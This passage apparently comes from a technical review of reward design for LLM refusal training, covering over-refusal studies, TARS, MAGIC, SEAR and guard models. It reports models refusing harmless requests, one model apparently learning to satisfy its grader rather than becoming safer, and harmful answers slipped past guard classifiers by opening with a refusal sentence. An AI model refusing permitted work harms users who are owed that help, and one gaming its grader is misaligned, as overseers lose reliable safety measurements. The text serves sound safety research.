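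Before training, a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless instructions made up 80% of the training objective, it still refused 71%. Rewriting the test requests to share fewer details with the harmful ones lowered the refusal rate to 45%. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate refusal with harmless parts of the training requests, including phrases as general as "Can you help me".

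They then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One had about 22,000 ordinary instructions, and the other had only 248 requests, made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful requests.

| Test | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
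| Refusals of difficult borderline prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests prevented most of the absurd refusals and made the model only slightly less safe, but it still refused more than half of the borderline prompts. This fine-tuning used no numerical penalty for harm, so the size of a penalty can't explain the refusals. Lowering λ may therefore do little for a model that has learned to react to the wrong words. Its training also needs to include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and give a low score for refusing them.

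### Refusal and safety across models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. This weakens the case for accepting over-refusal in exchange for safety. The study covered 21 open-weight models, four benchmarks and more than 7 million responses. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous along with some toxic ones.

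| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both measures, while Qwen2.5 did well on both. A model that accurately distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones can avoid both kinds of error.

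A developer who raises the penalty may still face a trade-off. The audit compares models that differ in ability and training data, whereas a developer adjusts the scores for one model. There can be a trade-off within each model even if one model is better than another on both measures. With only 21 models, the audit also can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. And the models are from earlier generations, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

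Over-refusal also affected some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Protection against abuse also varied by group. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate that Al Hasan and Biswas found for any group. An average refusal rate does not show either of these differences between groups.

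### Different scores for different prompts

One solution is to make the score for refusing depend on the prompt, so that a refusal scores well on a malicious request and badly on a harmless one.

The TARS method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses different models to score answers to harmful and harmless prompts. On prompts from harmful datasets, the reward depends only on safety. An answer gets 1 if a moderation model's highest harm score for it is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that harm score, so a plain refusal earns full marks. On harmless prompts, the reward is a general preference model's output, converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the model's written reasoning isn't in the required format, the reward is zero, which is the lowest score any output can get.

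The researchers briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model also refused harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts prevented this. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals further without making the model less safe.

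Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. Within a single training method, a higher share made the model safer against attacks but also made it refuse more. At equal levels of refusal, TARS produced a safer model than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or the same reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The TARS-trained model also reasoned for longer about less clear-cut requests, averaging 457 tokens on requests for advice that needs a qualified professional, compared with 290 on requests for hate speech.

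The separate rewards may not be the main reason for these results. Scoring answers to harmful prompts with the preference model instead gave nearly as good a balance between safety and refusal. The main advantage of separate rewards was a wider range of possible balances, including safer models that refused more.

### MAGIC's positive and negative scores

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful and harmless prompts to make them harder to judge, and a defender answers them. The defender's reward has two parts. The first is +1 if Qwen3Guard rates the answer safe and −1 if it rates it unsafe or controversial. The second is +0.5 if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −0.5 otherwise.

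| Prompt and output | Safety | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, safe refusal | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful prompt, safe answer | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful prompt, refusal with unsafe content | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful prompt, unsafe answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless prompt, safe answer | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless prompt, safe refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmless prompt, unsafe answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
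| Harmless prompt, refusal with unsafe content | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Refusing a harmless prompt scores +0.5, one point less than a safe answer. GRPO only compares outputs within a group, so a positive score does not by itself reinforce refusing. The scores on harmless prompts (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) correspond to λ = 1, with a threshold of 50%.

On harmful prompts, a refusal scores one point more than a safe reply that the guard doesn't classify as a refusal, such as general safety advice. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, by contrast, gives higher scores to such replies than to bare refusals.

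Every output that the guard classifies as safe has a positive total score, and every other output has a negative one. Wen and colleagues prove that if a refusal never scores below zero, neither does a defender that always gives its best response. The proof is sound, but it guarantees safety only by the guard's definition.

The results cover attacks from the WildGuardTest benchmark and two sets of harmless prompts, one worded plainly and one written to resemble attacks.

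| Model | Successful attacks: before / after | Plain harmless prompts answered: before / after | Attack-like harmless prompts answered: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% / 2.3% | 94.0% / 94.5% | 99.2% / 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8% / 0.9% | 93.6% / 88.8% | 100% / 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% / 1.2% | 90.8% / 93.2% | 99.2% / 96.8% |

The safety gains are large, and two of the models hardly refuse more than before. The 14B model refuses more, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval helpfulness test fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

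Wen and colleagues also trained the 7B defender without an attacker, using only prompts in their original wording. That model answered 99.6% of plain harmless prompts but only 49.6% of harmless prompts written like attacks. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that read like an attack, much as the models in Xue and colleagues' experiments had learned to refuse anything that shared wording with a harmful request. Training against rewritten prompts, both harmful and harmless, largely fixed this, but attacks from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, then succeeded 19.8% of the time, up from 12.7%.

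### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, keep TARS's division between harmful and harmless prompts but reward the model's reasoning differently. They found that current models rarely consider how they might carry out a harmful request, and that when a model's reasoning does become harmful, its final answer tends to as well. They argue that a model that can think through a dangerous interpretation and still return to a safe answer will be better at recognising when a request is harmless.

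Their method, SEAR, therefore rewards harmful reasoning on harmful prompts, up to a limit of 0.3, and separately rewards a safe final answer. The algorithm computes one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens. When Kim and Kumar instead summed the two rewards into a single score, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

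They combined safety against two kinds of attack and compliance with harmless prompts into a score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1.5B model, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
| 1.5B model, both rewards in a single score | 0.910 |
| SEAR, 1.5B model | 0.930 |
| TARS, 7B model | 0.909 |

About half of the gain over the answer-only reward came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and the rest from applying each reward to its own part of the text. The combined score is the quadratic mean of safety and compliance, which slightly favours unbalanced models. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance gets 0.906, while one with 90% on both gets 0.900. A model that safely refuses everything would get 0.707.

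SEAR was also the safest of four small models when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. But its reasoning may contain the harmful content that its answer leaves out. In the paper's example, the model goes through the steps of blackmailing someone before it refuses. A developer would have to hide such reasoning from users.

### Requests without a correct label

TARS, MAGIC and SEAR all require a training dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or not. The label is easy to choose for a request about a nerve agent or a school essay, but a request like the one about igniting a pyrotechnic charge has no correct label, because the harm depends on who is asking.

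MAGIC's scores show what happens when labels for such requests vary. Suppose annotators label a fraction e of them harmful, the model can't tell which ones, and the guard rates both a direct answer and a refusal as safe. The average scores are then

$$\text{answer: }1.5-e\qquad\qquad\text{refusal: }0.5+e$$

Refusing scores higher when e is above 50%, so the model learns to follow the majority of the labels. The amount of damage a rare malicious user could do doesn't affect what it learns. If 5% of the people asking about detonators intend to hurt someone, accurate labels would train the model to answer everyone, as long as the guard rates the answer as safe. If an overcautious annotator labels all such requests harmful, the model learns to refuse everyone.

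Replacing each label with a probability doesn't help by itself. Treating each of these requests as 5% likely to be harmful, and averaging the scores accordingly, produces the same totals. The designer also has to give more weight to mistakes with worse consequences, which again requires deciding how large the penalty should be.

A developer can avoid some of the problem by scoring the content of the answer instead of the prompt, as OpenAI's safe-completion reward does. This works only if some useful answer is acceptable no matter who is asking, and it makes training rely more on the model that judges the answers.

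### Graders that mistake refusal wording for safety

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a systematic error in guard models. They examined two datasets that developers use to train such models. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In the other, fewer than 1% of refusals were labelled harmful. A guard model can do well on this data by treating any refusal as safe, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

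To test this, the researchers added a short refusal sentence to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard, which was trained on the first dataset, originally flagged 67% of the harmful responses in one test. Adding the most effective refusal sentence at the start changed its verdict to "unharmful" for 38% of all the harmful responses, more than half of those it had flagged. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for less than 1%. Qwen3Guard was less vulnerable. A refusal sentence changed its verdict for an average of 3% of harmful responses with the 8B version and 7% with the smallest.

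Feng and colleagues tested the guards as classifiers and didn't train a model against them. If a guard provides the reward, a model might learn to open a harmful answer with an apology. Under MAGIC's scores, such an answer could get at most +1.5, the same as a real refusal, so training wouldn't favor it. The danger is greater if the reward also adds points for helpfulness, because the harmful answer could then score higher than a real refusal.

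MAGIC's results give a separate reason to be careful with such graders. Before training, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o both rated Qwen2.5-7B's answers to about 25% of the unmodified HarmBench prompts as harmful. After training with Qwen3Guard as the grader, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's figure included only answers with its highest harm rating. The two tests may have differed in other ways, and Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer grading. But the gap appeared only after training, which suggests that the model had partly learned to get good scores from Qwen3Guard instead of becoming safer.

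Better training data for guards seems to help. Two guards trained on Aegis2, a dataset that includes safe responses offering alternatives or explaining the danger, were hardly more sensitive to refusal sentences than to unrelated ones. In seven other guards, Feng and colleagues suppressed a small set of internal components associated with the error. On one benchmark, this lowered the average share of harmful responses that a refusal sentence could disguise from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised real refusals about as well as before.
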